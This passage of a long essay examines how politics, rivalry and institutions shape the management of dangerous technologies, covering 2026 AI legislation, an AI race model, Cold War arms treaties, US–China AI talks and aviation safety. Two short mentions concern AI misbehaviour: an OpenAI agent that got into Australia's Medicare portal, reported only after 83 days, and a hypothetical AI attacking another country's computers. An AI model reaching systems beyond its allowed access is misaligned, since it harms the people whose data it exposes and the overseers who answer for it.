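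Trump has tried to block state AI laws without a new federal law. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge these laws in court, and he cut off some broadband money to states whose AI laws his administration considered "onerous". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, and that the state replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC said that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements.

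Trump and the heads of six technology companies also signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors on 29 September 2026, the Associated Press reported. An accord can take much less time than passing a law, but no court can enforce this one, and a company could abandon its promises if keeping them became expensive.

The main attempt at a national law in Congress began as a bipartisan effort. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote a draft that would have stopped states from making certain AI rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and it would limit what states could require of AI developers on risk disclosure,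 audits and incident reports.

Democrats then won both the House and the Senate in the November elections. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. After the elections, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws remain in force and adding audits for companies that use AI to build new AI models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by 1 December, and she may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

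The election may therefore have made the bill both stricter and less likely to become law. Trump can veto any bill the new Congress passes from January, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. In early December 2026, the United States still had no general federal law on the safety of advanced AI. The parties are still cooperating, though. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new group on AI safety, and House leaders of both parties support tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China.

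The delay in Congress over AI rules seems to owe more to the president, industry lobbying and the argument over state powers than to a split among voters. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans, including large majorities of both parties, wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. They disagreed more about who could be trusted to make the rules. That year, with a Republican in the White House, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats told Pew that they trusted their country to regulate AI effectively.

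### Europe's law and its delay

The European Parliament approved the AI Act, a broad law, by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024. This fits Vogel's view that European parties find it easier to agree on risk. The law's duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were mostly due to begin in August 2026. But in July 2026 an amending law postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, *The National Law Review* reported. Supporters of the delay said the technical standards were not ready, and many also feared European companies would fall behind American and Chinese ones. Separate duties on the makers of general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025.

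The delay required Europe's governments and parliament to agree on a new law, so deadlock would have left the original dates in place. Lower polarisation can make it easier both to pass safety rules and to loosen them.

### How conflict exposes dangers

Political opponents have a reason to look for each other's mistakes, even if they care little about safety. Before Chernobyl, the Soviet Union had no opposition party that could ask about the fault in its reactors. In the United States, critics of nuclear power spent the early 1970s attacking the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest in both promoting and regulating the industry. Congress split the commission in 1974 and created a separate safety regulator, though this didn't prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Japan, where politics was calmer, did not separate the two jobs until 2012, after the Fukushima disaster.

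A 2002 statistical study by the economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess compared Indian states over several decades. It found that state governments gave out more food and disaster relief in response to crop failures and floods where more people read newspapers and where politicians faced more electoral pressure. Newspaper readership depends on literacy, so education may have contributed to this effect, although Besley and Burgess tried to account for other differences between states.

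Public criticism can also help after an accident with AI. A parliamentary inquiry in Australia made OpenAI explain why it had taken so long to report the Medicare breach.

But a free press and an angry opposition also raise false alarms. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a paper, since retracted, that suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Newspapers treated the link as an open question for years. The share of young children in England who had the vaccine fell from about 92% to 80%, and measles later returned. Conflict helps raise questions, but it doesn't ensure that people settle them correctly. In Cambridge the residents' board heard both sides, looked at the evidence and gave an answer that the losers accepted.

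### Lasting totalitarian rule

A government can be so stable that no one can correct it. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, uses the term "stable totalitarianism" for a regime that enforces complete obedience and lasts for centuries or millennia. Such a regime might have no coups or civil wars, so it would count as politically stable. It could also count as an existential catastrophe in Beckstead and Ord's sense, because it could destroy most of humanity's potential even if it didn't kill everyone.

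No totalitarian regime has lasted nearly that long. Nazi rule in Germany, for example, ended after 12 years. Such regimes have fallen because of foreign enemies, resistance at home or problems with succession. 80,000 Hours argues that advanced AI could help a dictator with all three by giving his state an overwhelming military lead, making surveillance far more thorough, and continuing to pursue his aims after his death.

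It roughly calculates that the chance of this happening over the next century or so is below 1%. The economist Bryan Caplan has estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. These are guesses about different events over different periods, so one can't be used to check the other. Both are high enough to matter, given how bad either outcome would be.

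Caplan also worries that governments frightened by risks such as pandemics or AI might introduce mass surveillance or create a powerful world body, which a dictator might later take over. 80,000 Hours takes this danger seriously but thinks the world may need strong international institutions anyway, and says it does not know how to weigh the two. Some safety measures carry less of this risk. A body that can inspect a few hundred laboratories and data centres would be much less useful to a dictator than one that can read everybody's messages.

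### Contained conflict and violence

Political conflict is contained when the people involved let votes and courts decide the outcome and nobody has to fear violence for taking part. American arguments over chemicals, gene splicing and AI have mostly been contained. Contained conflict improved some rules and slowed others, but there is little evidence that it usually prevents regulation altogether.

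The evidence that conflict makes a country less safe is much stronger for violence than for ordinary party disputes. Storms killed more people in Philippine provinces after years of heavy fighting, and civil war in Libya drove away the contractors who were due to repair the dams above Derna. No study of ordinary party disputes has found comparable harm to safety across many countries.

Threats against officials should be grouped with violence, even if nobody is hurt. Julie Ward and her colleagues surveyed American local health departments about roughly the first ten months of the pandemic, and more than half reported harassment of their staff. Some of the harassed officials left their jobs. When experts resign or keep quiet out of fear, a country loses their knowledge and criticism.

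Contained political conflict can also turn violent. On 6 January 2021, a crowd that refused to accept Trump's election defeat broke into the US Capitol and interrupted Congress's count of the electoral votes for several hours. Congress finished the count that night. If polarisation made such attacks common, it could damage the management of dangerous technology far more than it does by slowing new laws.

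## Must rival states be at peace before they can limit a shared danger?

Within a country, courts and elections can settle a political conflict. No such authority exists above the United States and Russia, or the United States and China, so a government that limits a dangerous technology has to worry that its rival will not do the same. Many people conclude that rival states must make peace before they can limit such a technology.

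"Peace" could mean only that two states aren't fighting, or that they no longer see each other as enemies. The second is much harder to achieve, and it is usually what people mean when they say the great powers must settle their differences before they can control AI or engineered pathogens.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the worry about rivals mathematically, as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winning team's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

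Each team's choice depends on how much it minds losing. On a scale where its own success is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0, a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins. If its enmity is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team that preferred a disaster to a rival's success would have an enmity above 1, which the paper leaves out.

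Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and one leads by Δ. The trailing team can win only by being less safe than the leader by more than Δ. This stops being worthwhile once the leader has lowered its own safety far enough, and the result is

*leader's safety level = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1*

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the safety level rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.2, the safety level reaches its maximum of 1 and the chance of disaster is zero.

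The middle case shows why the formula works. The trailing team could overtake by dropping its safety level to just under 0.3, which would give it about a 30% chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, there is a 50% chance of a success worth 0.6 to the trailing team. Both options have an expected value of about 0.3, so the trailing team gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader's safety level were above 0.5, the trailing team would be tempted to undercut it.

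So even in this model, rivals can avoid disaster without being friends, because some enmity is harmless if the lead is big enough. Enmity here measures how bad each side thinks a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. Two governments can therefore loathe each other and still have low enmity, provided both think the disaster would be far worse than losing.

The model depends on strong assumptions: the winner takes everything, all teams have the same level of enmity, precautions always cost speed, and everyone judges the danger correctly. In the model, a team can always achieve complete safety by going slowly enough, which may not be true of a technology nobody understands well. The teams also can't make agreements, so the model can't show whether rivals could reach one. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest that teams could use agreements to escape the race when it is especially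 dangerous.

### Should rivals know how far ahead they are?

The paper's most surprising result is that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster when two teams race, calculated from the paper's formulas, with each team's capability equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
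| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' | 67% | 42% |

The risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, but that ignorance is hard to maintain once they start building. When teams already know their own capabilities, revealing them to each other makes no difference to the risk in the first column and lowers it in the second. Openness can also raise the risk, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, so that skill counts for more than cutting corners, the risk at an enmity of 1 is 33% when teams keep their capabilities secret and 42% when they reveal them. The paper also notes that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements, an effect the formulas leave out.

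Adding teams can also raise the risk. With total ignorance, an enmity of 1 and the same range of 0 to 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 50% to 80%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of thinking. Very few of those projects could have competed with the leading companies, so the number of serious rivals was probably much smaller.

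### Why enemies might agree to stop

In the example with an enmity of 1, the leader has a 20% chance of success, so the race is worth 0.2 to the leader and nothing to the trailing team. Both would do better by halting if each valued life without the technology at more than 0.2 on the same scale. They wouldn't have to like each other, but each would need a way to check that the other had stopped. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues more generally that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

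Racing is also dangerous even if every team is careful. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that researchers use current AI systems to help make later ones safe. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI before the next one replaces it, so they do less safety work at every level of capability. A halt would give them time to catch up.

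Role-playing games give some idea of how people behave when they can negotiate. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game in which players act as governments and technology companies. Companies in the game told governments that they cared about safety but often gave it low priority internally. Even when players agreed to slow down, they struggled to trust each other and deception was common. The losing side in a race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete.

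These findings come from the recollections of the three people who ran the games, who were already worried about AI races. The players also knew that nobody would die. Still, the organisers changed their minds and came to think that success depends on an agreement that lets democratic and non-democratic governments each keep their independence. Such an agreement requires each side to accept that the other will survive, but not to reconcile with it.

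### How much danger does great-power rivalry add?

Toby Ord guessed that removing great-power war would cut existential risk over the century by a tenth, a reduction of about one in 60. He told Wiblin and colleagues that this was because countries would cooperate more on other dangers and build fewer weapons. For comparison, he guessed that climate change adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage points as a risk factor, mostly because it strains governments and relations between them.

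It isn't clear how much of Ord's figure comes from fighting. His examples of the kind of war he meant were the two world wars and, "perhaps as a cold example", the Cold War. Ending hostility between states would bring more cooperation and fewer weapons, but merely avoiding fighting might not. Rivals might also gain some of the benefit without peace if they can agree on particular dangers.

80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* estimates a chance of between 0.05% and 2% that war will directly cause an existential catastrophe in the next century. This excludes the indirect effects that Ord had in mind, so the two estimates can't be used to check each other. Both support the view that peace between great powers is an important security factor, but neither shows that those powers must be at peace before they can reach agreements.

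### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on several shared dangers during the more than 40 years they were enemies. One was fallout from nuclear tests. By the late 1950s, scientists were finding radioactive strontium from the tests in milk and children's teeth.

The two countries and Britain began negotiating a test ban in 1958 but couldn't agree on how to verify a ban on underground tests, which were hard to distinguish from earthquakes on instruments. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. That summer the negotiators stopped trying to ban underground tests and finished a treaty in less than two weeks. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect such explosions from outside the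 other's territory, so the treaty didn't need inspectors.

The three countries that made the treaty largely kept to it. There is no good evidence that any of them deliberately broke it, although some of their underground tests leaked radioactive material across borders. France and China never signed and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty did little to slow the arms race. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground.

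### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The superpowers negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty while Soviet-supplied missiles were shooting down American aircraft over North Vietnam. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968. Seven weeks later Soviet tanks entered Czechoslovakia, and the US Senate postponed its vote. The Senate still approved the treaty the following March.

The United States and the Soviet Union were able to agree because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb, and Moscow was especially afraid of a West German one. The Americans dropped a plan to share control of a nuclear fleet with their European allies, and in 1967 the two governments put forward identical drafts. The treaty required much more of other countries than of the two superpowers. It let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, in return for a vague promise to negotiate disarmament.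 The others promised not to acquire any and had to accept international inspections.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today, counting Israel but not South Africa, which gave up its weapons. We can't attribute the whole difference to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since many countries relied on an ally's weapons or never wanted their own. The treaty has also had serious failures. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Iraq worked on a bomb in secret while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

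### Smallpox

The campaign against smallpox was the most successful of these efforts. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed at a WHO meeting in Minneapolis that the disease be wiped out everywhere. He quoted Thomas Jefferson's letter to the inventor of the vaccine. The WHO accepted the plan the next year but gave it little money until 1967, when smallpox was still killing about two million people a year.

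Donald Henderson, an American, ran the intensified campaign against smallpox from Geneva. The Soviet Union donated well over a billion doses of vaccine, and American teams worked across West and Central Africa. Vaccinators learned to find each outbreak quickly and vaccinate the people around it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, while the country was at war with Ethiopia, and the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

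Smallpox was unusually easy for rivals to cooperate on. Neither superpower had to give up a weapon or let the other inspect its laboratories. It also helped that the virus had no animal host and its rash was easy to recognise. In the race model's terms, enmity was close to zero, because either superpower's success against smallpox also benefited the other.

The smallpox campaign also shows that war can delay success without making it impossible. Bangladesh had been free of the disease for more than a year when refugees returning after the 1971 war brought it back, and eliminating it again took until 1975.

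### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further than the test ban, because it outlawed a whole class of weapons. President Richard Nixon had made that easier in 1969 by renouncing American biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union. His advisers thought the weapons were unreliable in battle and added little to a nuclear arsenal, so the United States lost little by giving them up.

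The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union would probably have refused to sign if it had. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States destroyed its stockpile, while the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s trying to add inspections, but the American government rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of honest companies and defence laboratories. Wiblin and colleagues note that in 2020 the convention had just four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's.

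A ban can draw attention to a weapon. Wiblin and his co-hosts also mention that an earlier treaty against biological weapons inspired Japan's programme before and during the Second World War. The programme's founders reasoned that weapons Western powers wanted to outlaw must be especially good.

### Did agreement depend on near-disaster?

These four cases refute the claim that states must stop being enemies before they can limit a shared danger. Someone who believes that peace has to come first could object that the danger that led to cooperation was too great. The test ban came nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, and so did the first direct teleprinter line between Washington and Moscow. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, set up the line because slow messages had been so dangerous during the crisis. If rivals need a crisis like that before they cooperate, we can't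 rely on their cooperation. At Kennedy's lower estimate of a one-in-three chance of war, the world would have only about a 44% chance of getting through two such crises without war (⅔ × ⅔ ≈ 0.44).

The objection is strong for the test ban, although negotiations had begun four years before the crisis. It is weaker for the other three cases. China's first nuclear test, in 1964, did more to hurry the Non-Proliferation Treaty than any confrontation between the superpowers. Zhdanov made his proposal during the thaw after Stalin's death, and the Biological Weapons Convention dates from the calmer years around 1972. Milder relations probably helped in those two cases, but the superpowers still had thousands of nuclear weapons pointed at each other.

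Agreements between enemies can work, even though the Soviet biological programme violated one. The test ban, like the ban on biological weapons, had no inspectors, but it held because a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, unlike an illegal fermenter, is visible from far away.

Rival states can limit a danger without being at peace if each can check the other's compliance from outside. But dangers hidden in laboratories may need inspectors, and enemies tend to regard inspectors as spies. Soviet leaders resisted inspectors for decades. They first accepted extensive American inspections of their missiles in the 1987 treaty that eliminated medium-range missiles, when Mikhail Gorbachev was already improving relations. If new technologies are hard to see from outside, controlling them may depend more on good relations than controlling nuclear tests did.

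Renewed hostility can also end inspections. New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and let each inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine, and inspections never resumed.

The Cold War rivals were not openly at war with each other, so their agreements don't show what happens when states are fighting. India and Pakistan provide some evidence. They have a narrow agreement not to attack each other's nuclear sites, which doesn't limit either arsenal. They have exchanged lists of those sites every January since 1992, even after fighting each other in 1999 and 2025.

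### Nuclear talks in 2026

New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without binding limits on their arsenals (Averre, *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*, 2026). On 19 November, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, China, for the first summit of the three countries' leaders. In the last of the four points in their joint statement, they promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons" (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026).

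Trump, Xi and Putin set no date for the talks and made no commitment to cut weapons, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. Trump wants a new treaty that includes China, but China's much smaller arsenal is part of the obstacle. The Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) gives China more than 600 warheads and the United States and Russia more than 5,000 each. Equal limits would either let China build thousands more or require the United States and Russia to give up most of theirs. China has long said that those two countries should make large cuts first. Xi did propose a crisis communication system for the three powers, Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

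The three leaders also repeated a sentence from a 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Mint says the original statement helped lead to the missile treaty of 1987 and to large cuts in long-range weapons in 1991. But the sentence is a poor guide to what will follow, because the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, including Russia, issued it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

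Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports such treaties, told the Associated Press that the meeting could at best start a process. The summit also showed that warm relations between leaders don't guarantee progress. Trump called Putin "my friend" and hugged Xi, but they only promised to talk. Kennedy and Khrushchev had recently come close to war when they agreed to a treaty that stopped their countries from testing nuclear weapons in the open air.

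### The United States and China on AI

After a meeting at the White House in September 2026, the United States and China announced regular talks on advanced AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". The talks were due to begin by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Officials from the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

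Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, explained the aims of the new dialogue in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the US and China to share good ways to test advanced models before release. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other about serious incidents. Bessent added that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

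Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". The Chinese account was less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency as saying that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

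The rivalry continued throughout. Bessent said in the same interview that the United States would restrict sales of its advanced AI chips to China. Trump said at that week's summit of Pacific countries that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while China has been asking for more international cooperation, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thought the two sides might build trust by starting with something easier, such as farm trade.

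The dialogue is another example of rivals cooperating before they have settled their differences, but its announced aims are modest so far. None would limit how powerful an AI system either country can build. Sharing test methods would require little and could make both countries' models safer without revealing which side is ahead. The promise about military decisions is more demanding, but it would be very hard to check. Satellites can photograph missiles and large data centres, but they can't show whether an officer or a program chose a target. Limits on training powerful models would have a similar problem, because a data centre's size and electricity use don't reveal what its computers are doing. Verifying limits on AI would therefore be more like verifying a ban on biological weapons than one on nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

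The warning channel has better prospects, for the same reason as the line between Washington and Moscow. If an AI system made in one country started attacking computers in the other, both governments would want it to be clear that nobody had ordered the attack. But a government can only pass on what it knows, and it may depend on a company to tell it. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia, a friendly country, that one of its agents had got into the Medicare portal.

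## Do institutions matter more than stability and education, or do they depend on them?

International rules require the country where a plane crashes to investigate, and to notify the countries that registered, designed and built the plane as quickly as possible. The rules are the same for rich and poor countries, and for elected and military governments.

Aviation suggests that institutions may matter more than stability or education in managing dangerous technology. Institutions here are lasting rules, such as treaties, and the bodies that apply them, such as regulators, courts and inspectorates. If they matter most, a stable, well-educated country could still fail for lack of a good regulator, as Japan did at Fukushima, and an unstable country could succeed by having one. But a country has to set up, staff and fund its inspectorates, so institutions may themselves depend on education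 and political stability.

### How flying became safe

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington in bad weather descended too early and hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood what the air traffic controller's instructions allowed them to do. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

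In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, asked pilots to report their own mistakes. Many were reluctant, because the FAA could take away their licences. The next year NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, began to collect the reports instead. NASA removes the names and passes warnings to airlines and the FAA. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually escapes a penalty, although this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

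Congress also separated accident investigation from regulation. The National Transportation Safety Board belonged to the same government department as the FAA until 1975, when it became fully independent. It works out the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it can't make rules or punish anyone. Lawyers can't use its reports as evidence when they sue for damages. Its investigators can also blame the FAA more easily because they don't work for it.

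*Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, 2024) calculates a passenger's risk of death per boarding on commercial flights worldwide.

| Period | One death for every |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 boardings |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million boardings |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million boardings |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million boardings |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million boardings |

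The risk fell about 39-fold, roughly halving each decade. There was no sudden improvement after the American reforms of 1975 and 1976, so the figures don't show that these reforms caused the decline. Engines and navigation were also improving, but some of the better equipment came from learning about accidents. After the crash in Virginia, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Hundreds of small fixes like this would produce a steady decline.

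Individual cases are better evidence that institutions matter separately from schooling. In August 1997, a Korean Air jumbo jet crashed on Guam and killed 228 people, one of a series of fatal accidents at the airline. South Korea already had one of the best-schooled populations in the world. In 2000, Korean Air hired a manager from the American airline Delta to run its flight operations, and Korean Air changed how it trained and promoted pilots. It then went more than 20 years without another fatal accident. The airline could also afford new planes and simulators, but a rise in Koreans' schooling can't explain such a sudden change.

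Thailand repaired its aviation regulator after a coup. The army seized power in May 2014, and a year later the United Nations' aviation agency issued a public warning about how Thailand licensed its airlines. The military government set up a new regulator, which checked the airlines again, and the UN agency withdrew its warning in 2017. The streets were mostly calm by then, so the case shows only that a country can improve aviation safety without an elected or settled government.

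Independent bodies can also decay. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings led the flight-control software to push the nose down. The FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying the plane to Boeing's own employees. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that there could be about 15 more over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem, but the agency let the planes keep flying. In China, a plane crash killed 132 people in March 2022, and three years later the authorities still hadn't published a final report. China has one of the world's better air safety records, but other countries can't learn from an investigation if its findings aren't published.

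Aviation is also an unusually good place to learn from mistakes. Pilots share their passengers' risk, so they have a strong personal interest in safety. Crashes are hard to hide, and tens of millions of flights a year produce plenty of near misses to study. A laboratory leak, by contrast, may go unnoticed, and a society may not get the chance to apply what it learns from the first engineered pandemic. Confidential reporting should therefore transfer best to technologies that have many minor failures before a major one.

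### Did schools or institutions come first?

Economists have argued for more than 20 years about whether schooling produces good institutions or good institutions produce everything else. They are mostly trying to explain why some countries are rich and democratic, so their results bear only indirectly on safety.

Edward Glaeser and three colleagues argued in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004) that schooling matters more for economic growth than political institutions do. Countries with more schooling in 1960 grew faster over the next 40 years, but countries whose constitutions put more limits on their rulers did not. They also found that where people had more schooling, political institutions tended to improve over the next five years, but better institutions didn't predict gains in schooling. South Korea and Taiwan fit this account, since both became richer and better educated under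 dictators before becoming democracies.

Glaeser and his colleagues also criticised the usual scores for institutions because many of them measure how a government behaves, such as whether it seizes property, rather than whether any rule constrains it. A dictator who respects property gets a good score, even though he could start seizing it at any time.

The weak point in the comparison between well-schooled countries and others is that they also differ in many lasting ways, including religion, geography and colonial history. Any of these could have produced both the schools and the later democracy.

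Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, James Robinson and Pierre Yared (2005) tested whether schooling causes democracy in *From Education to Democracy?* by comparing each country with itself over time. If it does, a country should become more democratic after its schooling rises faster than elsewhere. They found no sign of this. The link between education and democracy disappeared once they accounted for lasting differences between countries.

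As in Mercer and Reed's study of disaster deaths, schooling may change too slowly for this method to detect an effect, and a child who starts school this year won't vote for more than a decade. In 2007, Matteo Bobba and Decio Coviello re-examined the question with a method designed for slowly changing data and found that education did predict democracy, but their method needs additional assumptions that are hard to check. The evidence suggests that more schooling does not reliably make a country democratic within a few years, and it may or may not do so within a few generations.

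In *Institutions, Human Capital, and Development* (2014), Acemoglu, Francisco Gallego and Robinson went further back in history and used instruments, which are factors that influence a supposed cause but should affect the outcome only through that cause. Their instruments for institutions were the death rates of early European settlers and local population density around 1500. They reasoned that Europeans set up harsher governments where they died quickly or found many people to exploit, and that some of these governments had lasting effects. For schooling, they used the number of Protestant missionaries in the early 20th century, because missionaries founded schools.

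Measured this way, institutions still had a large effect on how rich countries and regions are today, but the effect of schooling became much smaller. Earlier comparisons of countries had implied that a year of schooling was worth four to five times as much as studies of individual workers' pay suggested. The new estimates were close to those from the pay studies. Acemoglu and his co-authors also doubted that Europeans had brought good government to some colonies simply by being educated, because the Spaniards who conquered Peru seem to have been no less literate than the early settlers of North America.

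The instruments are open to serious doubt. Missionaries also brought medicine and printing, and deadly diseases can keep a country poor whatever its institutions are. David Albouy (2012) objected that, in the settler death rates Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson published in 2001, the figures for 36 of the 64 countries were taken from other countries. Acemoglu and his colleagues replied that their main result survived reasonable corrections. Even if it does, institutions that are good for business don't necessarily regulate safety well. The reactors that melted down at Three Mile Island and Fukushima were in rich countries.

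### Schools that taught obedience

In *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), the political scientist Agustina Paglayan found that countries in Europe and Latin America tended to expand primary schooling after civil wars. She argues that the violence frightened ruling elites, who hoped schools would teach the next generation to obey. She therefore questions the assumption that governments build schools to create capable citizens.

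Paglayan studies Chile most closely. The government put down a rebellion there in 1859 and passed a law on primary education the following year. It then expanded schooling in the provinces that had rebelled. Paglayan found that officials were more interested in teaching respect for authority than in winning those provinces over.

The pattern she found doesn't prove that fear was the motive everywhere. A government that has just won a civil war may also have a larger tax system and firmer control of its territory, which make it easier to build schools. Schools may also fail to teach what their founders intend, and children who learn to read can read things the government dislikes. Still, her work reverses the usual account, in which a country first becomes stable and then educates its people. It also suggests that years of schooling are a poor measure of the kind of education that helps a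 society manage technological risks, since a technician who has learned never to contradict a superior may be less likely to report a fault.

### What happens when a study holds institutions constant?

Whether institutions or stability and education came first determines how to read nearly every study that compares countries. In a hypothetical country, each extra year of average schooling directly prevents 0.5 accidents a year, because workers follow instructions better. It also raises the quality of the inspectorate by half a point, and each point prevents two accidents a year. The extra year of schooling therefore prevents another 1.0 accidents through the inspectorate, and 1.5 in total.

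| Country | Years of schooling | Inspectorate score | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| B | 9 | 4.5 | 18.5 |
| C | 9 | 4 | 19.5 |

Country B is what A would look like with one more year of schooling. But a regression that holds institutions constant in effect compares A with C, which has the same inspectorate as A, and gives an effect of 0.5, a third of the true total. That estimate is correct for the direct effect, but a reader who takes it as the whole effect will greatly underestimate how much schooling matters.

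The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Suppose that schooling does nothing for the inspectorate and that honest government produces both. A study that leaves out institutions will then find an effect of 1.5, although building more schools would prevent only 0.5 accidents. Both explanations can produce the same figures, so no regression on those figures can show which is correct. That requires outside evidence about whether schooling improves institutions, the question on which Glaeser and Acemoglu disagree.

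Two air crash investigations suggest that an institution can borrow expertise from abroad but still needs some stability to do its work. After the second 737 MAX crash, Ethiopia sent the plane's recorders to France because it lacked the equipment to read them. Only about half of adult Ethiopians could read, but international rules allowed the country to borrow foreign specialists for the investigation. When a missile brought down a Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, fighting kept the Dutch investigators from examining the wreckage on the ground for more than three months.

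Institutions therefore seem to depend heavily on basic civil order and access to a small number of specialists, less on average years of schooling, and even less on whether political parties get along. Government money and honesty also matter, and a poorly schooled country may struggle to supply either over the long run. It will also find it hard to keep borrowing specialists for everything.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

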